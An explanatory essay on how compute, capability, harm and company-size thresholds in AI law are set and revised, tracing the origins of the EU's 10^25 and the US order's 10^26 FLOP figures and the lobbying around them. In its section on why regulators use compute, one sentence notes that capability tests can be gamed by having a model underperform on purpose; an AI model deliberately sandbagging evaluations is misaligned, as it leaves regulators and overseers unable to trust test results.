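# How technical thresholds in AI governance are set, and who influences them

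## What is a technical threshold, and what depends on where it is set?

A technical threshold is a measurable value that decides whether a duty, a test or a power to intervene applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. Most fields of law contain rules like this. An American bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as systemically important, and the Federal Reserve supervises it more closely. A business with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue is exempt from the record-keeping duties of the Fair Labor Standards Act.

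The first technical thresholds in AI law date from 2023 and 2024, and they already determine which obligations a company has. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the large-scale risks it poses, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. A company whose model is below the threshold mostly has to provide documentation and have a copyright policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, compared both thresholds with the models that existed in July 2024 and found that a handful had probably passed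 the European one, while no developer had reported passing the American one. At that time, the tenfold difference determined whether a rule applied to the leading models or only to their successors.

Thresholds in AI governance come in five main kinds:

- A compute threshold counts the arithmetic that went into training a model. The EU's 10^25 is one.
- A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. The AI Act's heavier duties formally attach to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
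- A harm threshold counts deaths, injuries or money. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time), calls a risk catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- A company-size threshold looks at the developer. SB 53 keeps its fullest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.
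- A modification threshold decides when a changed model becomes a new one. California's earlier bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, put this point at 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model on narrower material.

Laws combine these kinds of threshold. In the AI Act, exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has the relevant capabilities. The developer may rebut that presumption, and the Commission may also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of business users. Combining thresholds partly makes up for the weaknesses of each kind. Company size, for example, is a poor basis for AI rules. Bommasani and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a hugely influential model, and to large firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. A headcount rule would miss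 DeepSeek but cover those large firms.

### Training compute

Compute thresholds, which have dominated AI law so far, are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 operations would take roughly a thousand such chips a full year, and longer in practice, since chips rarely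 run at their peak.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. The same model would cross that threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. In 2024, Meta published figures of 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens for its Llama 3.1 405B model. These give about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the 10^26 in American laws. The formula is a rule of thumb that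 covers only the main training run. For designs that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those parameters count.

### Why regulators use a proxy

Regulators use compute as a proxy for harm because harm is hard to measure in advance. Heim and Koessler describe problems with the alternatives. Direct estimates of risk have little history to draw on and must cover a huge number of scenarios. Capability tests are more closely related to risk, but a developer can run them only once there is a model to test, experts disagree about how to design them, and a company can choose flattering tests or have its model underperform on purpose. Compute avoids these problems. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the data centre that supplied the chips can check it without seeing the model. Compute also rises with the cost of training. At 2024 prices, Heim and Koessler estimate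 that the computing for the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. A high threshold therefore doesn't affect most university groups and small firms.

Compute is convenient to measure, but it is an imprecise guide to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is the error in its predictions. Lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Each of these three relationships is imprecise, and risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" and argue that it should serve only as a first filter. Exceeding the threshold should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. They allow a few precautions,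 such as protecting the model from theft, to apply immediately, provided the developer can drop them if the model proves harmless.

A threshold can catch harmless models, which wastes the time of developers and officials, or miss dangerous ones. Raising it makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Heim and Koessler compare three options, based on the models that existed in 2024. A threshold of 10^26 would catch only models beyond the best of that time, and might miss some that were already risky. A threshold of 10^25 would also catch the best existing models, and one of 10^24 would add a wide safety margin but cause many false alarms. They also argue that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. That seems right, since a false alarm does less harm if the developer only has to fill in a form than if it loses a product launch.

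Measurement can't settle how to weigh the errors, because that is a judgement about who should bear the consequences of a mistake. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) design a limit on the computing that companies may use to make AI more capable. They say openly that they would much rather count some harmless work towards the limit than leave out work that speeds up AI development. A developer trying to meet a launch date could reasonably prefer the opposite.

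Missed models have become the more pressing problem since 2024. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that some of these models advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. A rule based only on a 10^26 threshold would miss these models.

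### Four decisions in one number

Setting a threshold like 10^25 involves at least four choices: which quantity to measure, how to count it, where to draw the line, and who may change the threshold later. Different people can make these choices, in different places and years, and a group that loses on one may make up for it on another.

The choice of what to measure can matter more than the value at which a threshold is set. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace their progress with common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the loss a model reaches at the end of its first and longest stage of training. Kaplan replied that pretraining loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. According to a Chinese news summary of his article, IT之家's *Anthropic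 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149 on an index of capability that Anthropic uses, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model. Compute thresholds have the same problem, because compute is used to predict capability through its effect on loss. The example also casts doubt on Heim and Koessler's expectation, reasonable in 2024, that improvements after pretraining would rarely let a model overtake others that used far more compute.

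People argue about where to draw the line, and that decision gives a threshold its name. The origins of the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds need a separate history.

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and the plausible methods give different totals. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out trial runs and later refinement. A recital in the explanatory preamble of the EU's AI Act goes further and includes everything a developer does to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known relation between compute and performance is based on pre-training, that other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and that fine-tuning adds little compute, usually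 about 1 per cent. The largest addition they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14 per cent.

Small percentages can still decide whether a model crosses a threshold. If pre-training took 9 × 10^24 operations, adding 1 per cent would leave the model under the EU threshold, while adding 14 per cent would put it over. Synthetic data is harder to count, because one model may generate the text on which another trains, and someone has to decide which model's total includes the compute used to generate it. Heim and Koessler treat the question of what to include as important. They are less concerned about the exact method of measuring pre-training compute, since that compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that keeps using more compute will soon pass any threshold, whichever method is used. The same growth would not push a company over the threshold if it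 could build a leading model with less compute and wanted to stay below.

A threshold's effect also depends on who decides whether a company meets it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that left companies to determine for themselves whether it covered them, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

Whoever can revise a compute threshold, or decline to, controls what the law covers, because developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. The rate is disputed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Its own analysis, which includes later stages of training, finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025)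 also finds faster progress than earlier work did, though its results are broadly consistent with that work. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. If it falls sixteenfold a year, the same capability will need less than 4 × 10^23, far below every general-purpose threshold now in law.

The technical facts also don't determine whether a revision should raise or lower the threshold. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower it, so that it still covers models with the same capabilities. Heim and Koessler point out that greater efficiency is also a reason to raise it, because cheaper training brings more and more small developers into scope. Better knowledge of which models are harmless would be another reason to raise it. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its thresholds, and Biden's order gave the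 Secretary of Commerce the job of revising the thresholds it set. Bommasani and colleagues want officials to be able to change the quantity being measured as well as the threshold value, which would reopen all four decisions.

Counting rules and powers of revision probably attract the least attention of the four. A number such as 10^25 or 10^26 is easy to report or demand, but a rule on synthetic data has no headline figure and takes several minutes to explain. Legislators vote on the number in public, while much of the counting and nearly all of the revising happen later, in guidance and secondary rules, when most people who followed the bill have moved on. The effects also fall on a few companies near the threshold, which have good reason to study the details. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, warns that early choices at this stage,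 including which companies the rules should cover, will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

### Salience, intensity and capture

Salience is the amount of attention that the public and elected politicians give an issue. AI as a whole may be highly salient while the definition of training compute has almost no salience. The California report appeared online as a draft in March 2025 with a form for comments, and it drew a little over 60 responses, the vast majority from academics, businesses and campaigning or research organisations. The draft covered much more than thresholds, so the responses are only a rough sign of who comments on thresholds.

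Intensity of preference is how much people care about an outcome, and so how much money or effort they will put into getting it. A company whose product could be delayed may pay lawyers and engineers to work on one clause for a year, while a citizen who would mildly prefer a stricter clause will not write a letter about it.

Capture occurs when a group, through its own efforts, consistently shifts a rule away from the public interest and towards its own interests. The group could be an industry, but it could also be researchers or campaigners. Proving capture requires showing who asked for the rule, who decided on it, and that a different rule would have served the public better. It is not enough to show that a company got the rule it asked for, since officials may have adopted that rule because it was sensible.

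Low salience (few people are paying attention) is easy to confuse with unequal intensity (a few people care much more than the rest), because people seldom hold strong views on a subject they have never heard of. The difference would show if every voter and legislator in Europe received a clear briefing on how the EU counts synthetic data. If a small group had been shaping the rule because others weren't paying attention, the rule should come under pressure. If the others simply cared less, they would do nothing after reading the briefing, and the same few companies would keep sending their lawyers. It therefore remains to be found out whether small groups have captured AI's thresholds and, if so, whether low salience or unequal intensity explains it.

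## Where did the 10^25 and 10^26 compute thresholds come from?

Both thresholds date from the second half of 2023. A group of researchers used 10^26 as an example in a July paper, President Biden put the same figure into an executive order in October, and EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December. It is fairly clear who wanted a compute threshold, but much less clear who chose the two values.

### An example in a research paper

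*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that governments should set safety standards for the most capable models, make developers register and report, and perhaps require licences. Rules like these need a definition of the models they cover. An appendix to the paper listed several options but made no definite recommendation. The simplest was to assume that any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) might be dangerous if its training took more than a set amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". The paper used the same figure, again as an example, to illustrate a blanket exemption for smaller models, so that academics and small companies would know that the rules did not apply to them. A footnote put the cost of that much compute at nearly $100 million or more.

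They used compute for largely the same reasons that Heim and Koessler gave a year later, but did not explain why they chose 10^26 over 10^25 or 10^27. The closest they came to an explanation was their view that no existing general model seemed dangerous enough to regulate in this way, but that the next generation might be. A threshold meant for the next generation has to lie above the compute used for current models, and 10^26 did. A year later, Heim and Koessler found that no developer had reported passing it.

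Anderljung and colleagues also foresaw two problems with compute thresholds. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula tied to new models' test scores, much as American law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation, because developers learn to do more with the same compute. They also suggested some minimal rules for releasing models within a factor of 10 or 100 of the threshold, because someone could take a freely available model just below it and train it further. Neither the American order nor the European agreement included the formula.

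The contributors listed these employers and affiliations:

- AI companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere For AI, the research arm of the company Cohere.
- Think tanks and other non-profits: the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for a New American Security, the Brookings Institution, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Convergence Analysis, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, the Andrew W. Marshall Foundation and the Collective Intelligence Project.
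- Universities and academic institutes: Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Harvard, Toronto and its Schwartz Reisman Institute, Virginia, Washington, UCLA and the Vector Institute.
- A law firm, Akin Gump.

Eight of the 24 listed an AI company as their affiliation, four of them OpenAI, and a ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The paper also thanks Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for comments, along with Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on extreme risks from AI. The industry was therefore well represented when 10^26 first came under discussion, though the paper says that those listed did not necessarily agree with all of it. One contributor, Sara Hooker of Cohere, later became a prominent critic of compute thresholds. In 2024 she wrote that they were "shortsighted and likely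 to fail to mitigate risk", according to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*.

Anderljung and colleagues also warned about regulatory capture. Regulators of advanced technology need expertise that private companies hold, so their rules may come to favour industry. They therefore wanted detailed input from academics and civil society before any government put the proposals into practice. The White House issued its executive order on AI less than four months after the paper was published.

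### The American order

Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. Section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act, a law from the time of the Korean War, to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, how they protected those parameters from theft, and how the model did in tests for dangerous abilities such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. Until the Commerce Department worked out its own criteria, the duty applied above these values:

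| What a company had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A model of any kind | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking between machines |

A cluster with a capacity of exactly 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum. At a more realistic 40 per cent of that maximum, it would need about a month. The government would therefore have known about any single site that could train a reportable model in about a month or less. Whoever chose these two thresholds seems to have worked them out with some care.

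The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, and section 4.2 gives no reason for either. A lower value would be justified because models of DNA or proteins are usually much smaller than chatbots and their possible misuse is more specific. Even if the drafters took 10^26 from *Frontier AI Regulation*, they must have got the biological threshold from somewhere else, because Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow models out of their definition and named models that optimise the virulence of pathogens as a case for separate, more targeted rules.

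The order also told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The published values were therefore placeholders, and the executive branch would set later ones with required input from national security officials. Congress never voted on any of these values. President Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025. According to Fortune (2025), his administration said the order had "established unnecessarily burdensome requirements" for AI companies. The 10^26 figure remained in use after the repeal because state legislators had begun to adopt it.

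### RAND's part in the order

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, helped write the reporting requirements. Brendan Bordelon of Politico first reported this in December 2023, and a summary of his article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) calls them "a driving force" behind the requirements. RAND accepts that its researchers contributed but disputes how much. Its spokesperson first described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 RAND told Fox News, in *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, that its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had "no role" in crafting the order, and that its researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked.

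The story drew attention because of RAND's funding. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that the foundation had given RAND $5.5 million that April for research on risks from advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both grants. He had earlier overseen technology and national security policy in Biden's White House, and in September 2023 he became one of five trustees of a body that oversees Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee" and said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings. Open Philanthropy denied that money motivated it, its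 funders or its grantees.

RAND's Jeff Alstott, another former White House official, was lobbying for stronger measures that spring. In April he emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because the document was not yet final. The reporting requirement Biden signed in October was much milder than licensing.

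Bordelon obtained a recording of a meeting at which some of RAND's employees raised concerns about its AI work. He told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that it was not necessarily unusual for officials to move from the White House to a think tank that still advises it, but that people were worried about the link to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members see advanced AI as a threat to human survival. He also thought that the foundation's money made it hard for sceptics in Washington to speak on the record.

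The most detailed public account of the drafting, and the most partisan, is a letter that Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent to Matheny in September 2024 to demand documents about RAND's role. Cruz presents the order as a way for the Biden administration to spy on Americans and restrict their speech, calls the government's planned safety standards "woke", and wrongly describes Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the letter is about social media rather than AI models. Its specific claims about the order are more useful because Cruz gives sources that others can check. He cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4, and says that all six recommendations Alstott made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023 appeared in the order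 six weeks later.

Another dispute concerns how experts with ties to the foundation came to work in government. Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. As a White House official, he hired Ben Buchanan from the center to work on AI policy, under a law that lets universities lend staff to the government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that some people have called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Buchanan replied that he had broken no laws or ethics rules and had taken instructions only from Biden and his senior staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper notes that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared funder doesn't prove that anyone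 was following instructions.

None of these accounts identifies who picked 10^26. Cruz, who had reason to assign blame, doesn't mention the number. RAND's researchers may have proposed it, White House staff may have taken it from *Frontier AI Regulation*, or both groups may have arrived at it separately. The match between the paper and the order is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because people who think in powers of ten and want to cover only the next generation of models have very few values to choose from, and in 2023 the obvious one was 10^26. Yacine Jernite, who leads policy research at the AI company Hugging Face and thinks the measure is becoming obsolete, told the Associated Press that it had emerged in "good faith".

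It is also unclear whom the threshold favoured. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing regime would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that rules aimed at frontier models burden only the richest companies and so help everyone else. Both arguments apply to rules that place a real burden on companies. This threshold triggered a duty to report on models that no company was yet known to have trained, so it had little effect on competition either way.

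### The European negotiations

The EU reached its threshold after a much more public fight. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and wrote it to regulate uses of AI, with strict rules for risky ones such as those in hiring or policing. General-purpose models didn't fit that plan well. By autumn 2023, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were negotiating in closed meetings called trilogues, with the Commission taking part. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis published soon after the deal, describes whether to regulate the models themselves as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the talks.

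Under the Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, developers of foundation models of any size would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to involve independent experts. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a three-tier compromise plan for the trilogue of 24 October. Transparency duties would apply to all foundation models, and additional duties would apply to "very capable" models, which the plan would identify by training compute. A third set of rules would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users.

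In an unsigned position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google rejected all the measures of size. It argued that more compute means more capability only if the design, training method and data stay the same, and in practice all three keep changing. Small models such as Mistral 7B were already doing surprisingly well. Two models could also use the same amount of compute even though only one developer had checked its data and tested for safety. Google thought regulators should test what a model does instead of inspecting how it was built, as they do when they crash-test cars.

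Much of this criticism has held up, as Anthropic's low-compute models of 2026 show, but Google's alternative was weaker. Google conceded in the same paper that the necessary tests were "not commonly established or defined". It proposed leaving the methods, and the decision about which models to cover, to voluntary codes or similar forums, with an expert authority organising the work. The Act would have contained no usable threshold when it passed, and the companies would have helped to write one later.

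European companies objected too. *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by the European AI Forum and the AI companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, published on the day of the October trilogue, called the compute definition inadequate, impractical and easy to evade. It proposed sorting models by openness instead. A developer that published its model, an analysis of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have few further duties. One that kept its model closed would face outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards. The heaviest duties would then have fallen on closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whatever their size.

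The statement also gets the unit wrong. It defines FLOPS as operations per second, which is a speed rather than a total, and says the figure generally relates to ordinary processors (CPUs), not the graphics chips (GPUs) on which companies train these models. A year later, the Associated Press also described 10^26 as a number of calculations per second. That companies lobbying against a compute threshold misunderstood what it counted suggests that few other people were in a position to argue about its value.

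On 18 November France, Germany and Italy went further than the companies and asked that foundation models face no binding rules. According to Agence Europe's November news report *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. They wanted a code of conduct under which developers would publish information about their models, with sanctions only after repeated breaches. The Parliament wanted the rules in the law. Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, had said on 15 November that delegating the matter to a later body was "not the desired scenario".

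Support for a compute threshold came mainly from researchers and campaigners worried about severe risks. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Anderljung works, with introducing the idea of identifying capable models by their compute. It also cites the July paper and its 10^26 example. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI safety rules in several countries, also defended the measure. Its director, Anthony Aguirre, told the Associated Press that compute was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have".

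The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, and most of the parties could find something of their own in it:

| Who | What they asked for | What the December agreement contained |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish presidency | A compute threshold for very capable models and a user threshold for widely used systems | The compute threshold, with user numbers as another ground for putting a model in the top tier |
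| Parliament | Binding duties for all foundation models | Binding documentation and copyright duties for most models, and risk duties only for the top tier |
| Google | No compute or user criteria; benchmarks and voluntary codes | A compute criterion that developers could rebut, benchmarks as a further criterion, and codes of practice as a way to comply |
| European AI Forum and three companies | No compute definition; lighter duties for open models | A compute definition, and lighter duties for open models outside the top tier |
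| France, Germany and Italy | A code of conduct instead of binding rules | Binding rules, with codes of practice as a way to comply |

Compute entered the debate towards the end of the legislative process, and the negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations before settling on 10^25. At Jack Clark's 2024 prices, discussed below, the chip time for 10^21 operations cost about $700, and a threshold that low would have covered student projects. The chip time for 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, and a threshold that high would have left the strictest tier empty.

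No negotiator seems to have published an account of who proposed 10^25 or why. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* says that the Commission guided the agreement and that it drew on the Spanish proposals, but doesn't attribute the number to anyone. It also points out that nobody had explained how 10^25 related to the 10^26 in the July paper, or whether the Act's "high-impact capabilities" meant the same as the paper's "sufficiently dangerous capabilities".

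The EU probably chose 10^25 because the AI Act defines its top tier as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so the threshold had to be low enough to cover the leading models of 2023. The legal analysis assumes that it covered GPT-4. Among the neighboring powers of ten, 10^26 would have covered no models at the time, and 10^24 would have covered many well behind the frontier. If this explanation is right, the American and European thresholds differ because Biden's order was meant for the next generation of models and the AI Act for the current one.

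The lobbying we know about fits this reading. Google and the European companies argued unsuccessfully against any compute threshold, and did not ask in their papers for a higher or lower one. If anyone lobbied for 10^25 in particular, they did so in private.

### What the factor of ten meant

Jack Clark worked out the practical difference in March 2024. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed that a company rents Nvidia H100 chips, the best then widely available, at $2 an hour and gets 40 per cent of their theoretical speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second:

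operations per chip-hour = 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18

10^25 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 3.47 million chip-hours ≈ $6.9 million

Clark then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gives about $10 million for the European threshold and $104 million for the American one. The calculation takes some inside knowledge. Nvidia's data sheet lists a speed twice as high as the one he used, but it relies on a shortcut that developers generally can't use in training. Clark says the sheet doesn't contain enough information to work this out: "you just have to know". A regulator who used the published speed would have estimated half the cost.

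Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that the French company Mistral had already passed the European threshold with its Mistral Large model, and predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. Clark had a stake, since his company, Anthropic, was training some of the largest models. But his arithmetic is easy to check, and without the extra 50 per cent his figures agree with Heim and Koessler's estimates of $7 million and $70 million.

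Europe attached stricter duties to its lower threshold than the United States did to its higher one, the reverse of Heim and Koessler's advice that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. At 10^25, a company in Europe had to carry out tests and reduce the risks, whereas at 10^26 an American company had to send the government information, including the results of any safety tests. The European right to rebut the presumption narrows this difference a little, but a developer spending about $10 million could still face heavier duties in Europe than one spending ten times as much faced in America.

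### A threshold with published reasons

People who set a compute threshold can explain their choice publicly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, has drafted a treaty to do so. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how MIRI's staff chose these values.

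MIRI's staff admit that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Scaling laws relate compute to loss, but nobody can reliably translate loss into abilities such as doing AI research. The laws also assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI's staff believe that today's leading models are not yet dangerous in the sense that matters to them but may be close, so they set the limit well below those models. They compare this to braking when driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. A run of 10^24 operations costs about $1 million, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute.

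Practical concerns also shaped the values. The lower threshold is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident. Small groups of chips are hard to monitor, and the treaty would leave groups of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, but sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's staff also expect that the treaty will take a year or two to come into force, and that developers will learn to do more with the same compute in that time.

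Someone who accepted all of these arguments could still prefer 10^23 to 10^24. MIRI's staff call the values their best guess and say that negotiators should revisit them. Their job was easier than the White House's or the EU's, because they didn't have to bargain with opponents or regulate companies. They published their assumptions, so a reader can test them. They cite the older estimate of algorithmic progress, in which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and add that the recent trend looks much faster. At the threefold rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations in two years' time would match one that takes 9 × 10^24 today. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a range that starts at sixteenfold. At that rate, the model would match one that takes about 2.6 × 10^26 today, and MIRI's limit would be too high by MIRI's own standard.

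## Who interprets and updates the EU threshold after the law is passed?

The AI Act sets the 10^25 threshold in Article 51 and leaves most later decisions about it to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission decides which models above the threshold deserve an exception, which models below it should count anyway, and when to propose a new number. It explained how it interprets the law in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, fifteen days before the duties took effect.

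The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission also writes the procedure for testing models and imposing those fines. In April 2026 the technology trade association CCIA Europe asked for "significant improvements" to a draft of that procedure in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026).

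### Contesting the presumption

A developer has to estimate its model's total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the total to two significant figures and explain the calculation. If the estimate is lower, the developer has to keep counting compute, because later training may take the model over the threshold.

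The developer can argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast test results. The Commission considers whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. Before rejecting an argument, it must show the developer a draft decision and hear the developer's reply. The heavier duties apply while the Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses risks that its developer must manage.

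The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the standard rises as models improve. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations would have been hard to exempt in 2023 but should be much easier now. The Commission can therefore relax the rule one model at a time without changing the threshold. The Act requires a public list of models with systemic risk, but the guidelines don't commit the Commission to publishing a developer's arguments or its reasons for accepting them.

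### Designation and delegated acts

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The duties then start when the developer learns of the decision, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

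Changing the 10^25 threshold itself requires a delegated act, which is secondary law that the Commission drafts under powers the legislature has given it. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and add benchmarks and other indicators. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by three months. They can block a delegated act but can't rewrite it. A proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 would become law unless a majority in either body voted against it.

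Several bodies advise the Commission or share its work:

| Body | Who chooses its members | Part in the thresholds | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The Commission, of which it is a part | Drafts guidelines, handles notifications and enforces the rules | Guidelines and consultation drafts, but not developers' confidential files |
| Joint Research Centre | The Commission, as its in-house science service | Supplies evidence and runs a pool of experts on classifying models | The guidelines acknowledge the pool's advice without naming the experts or reproducing it |
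| Scientific panel | The Commission, from experts independent of AI developers | Can issue alerts about particular models | Members' declarations of interests |
| AI Board | National governments, one representative each | Comments on drafts and helps to assess codes of practice | The Act sets no general duty to publish its papers |
| Advisory forum | The Commission, from industry, civil society and academia, with permanent seats for some agencies and the European standards bodies | Gives advice | An annual report |

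The only outside bodies that choose any of these people are national governments and the agencies and standards bodies that send their own representatives to the forum. Independent experts can still disagree with the Commission, but an organisation that wants a different threshold has few bodies to approach besides the Commission and the ministries that advise it through the Board.

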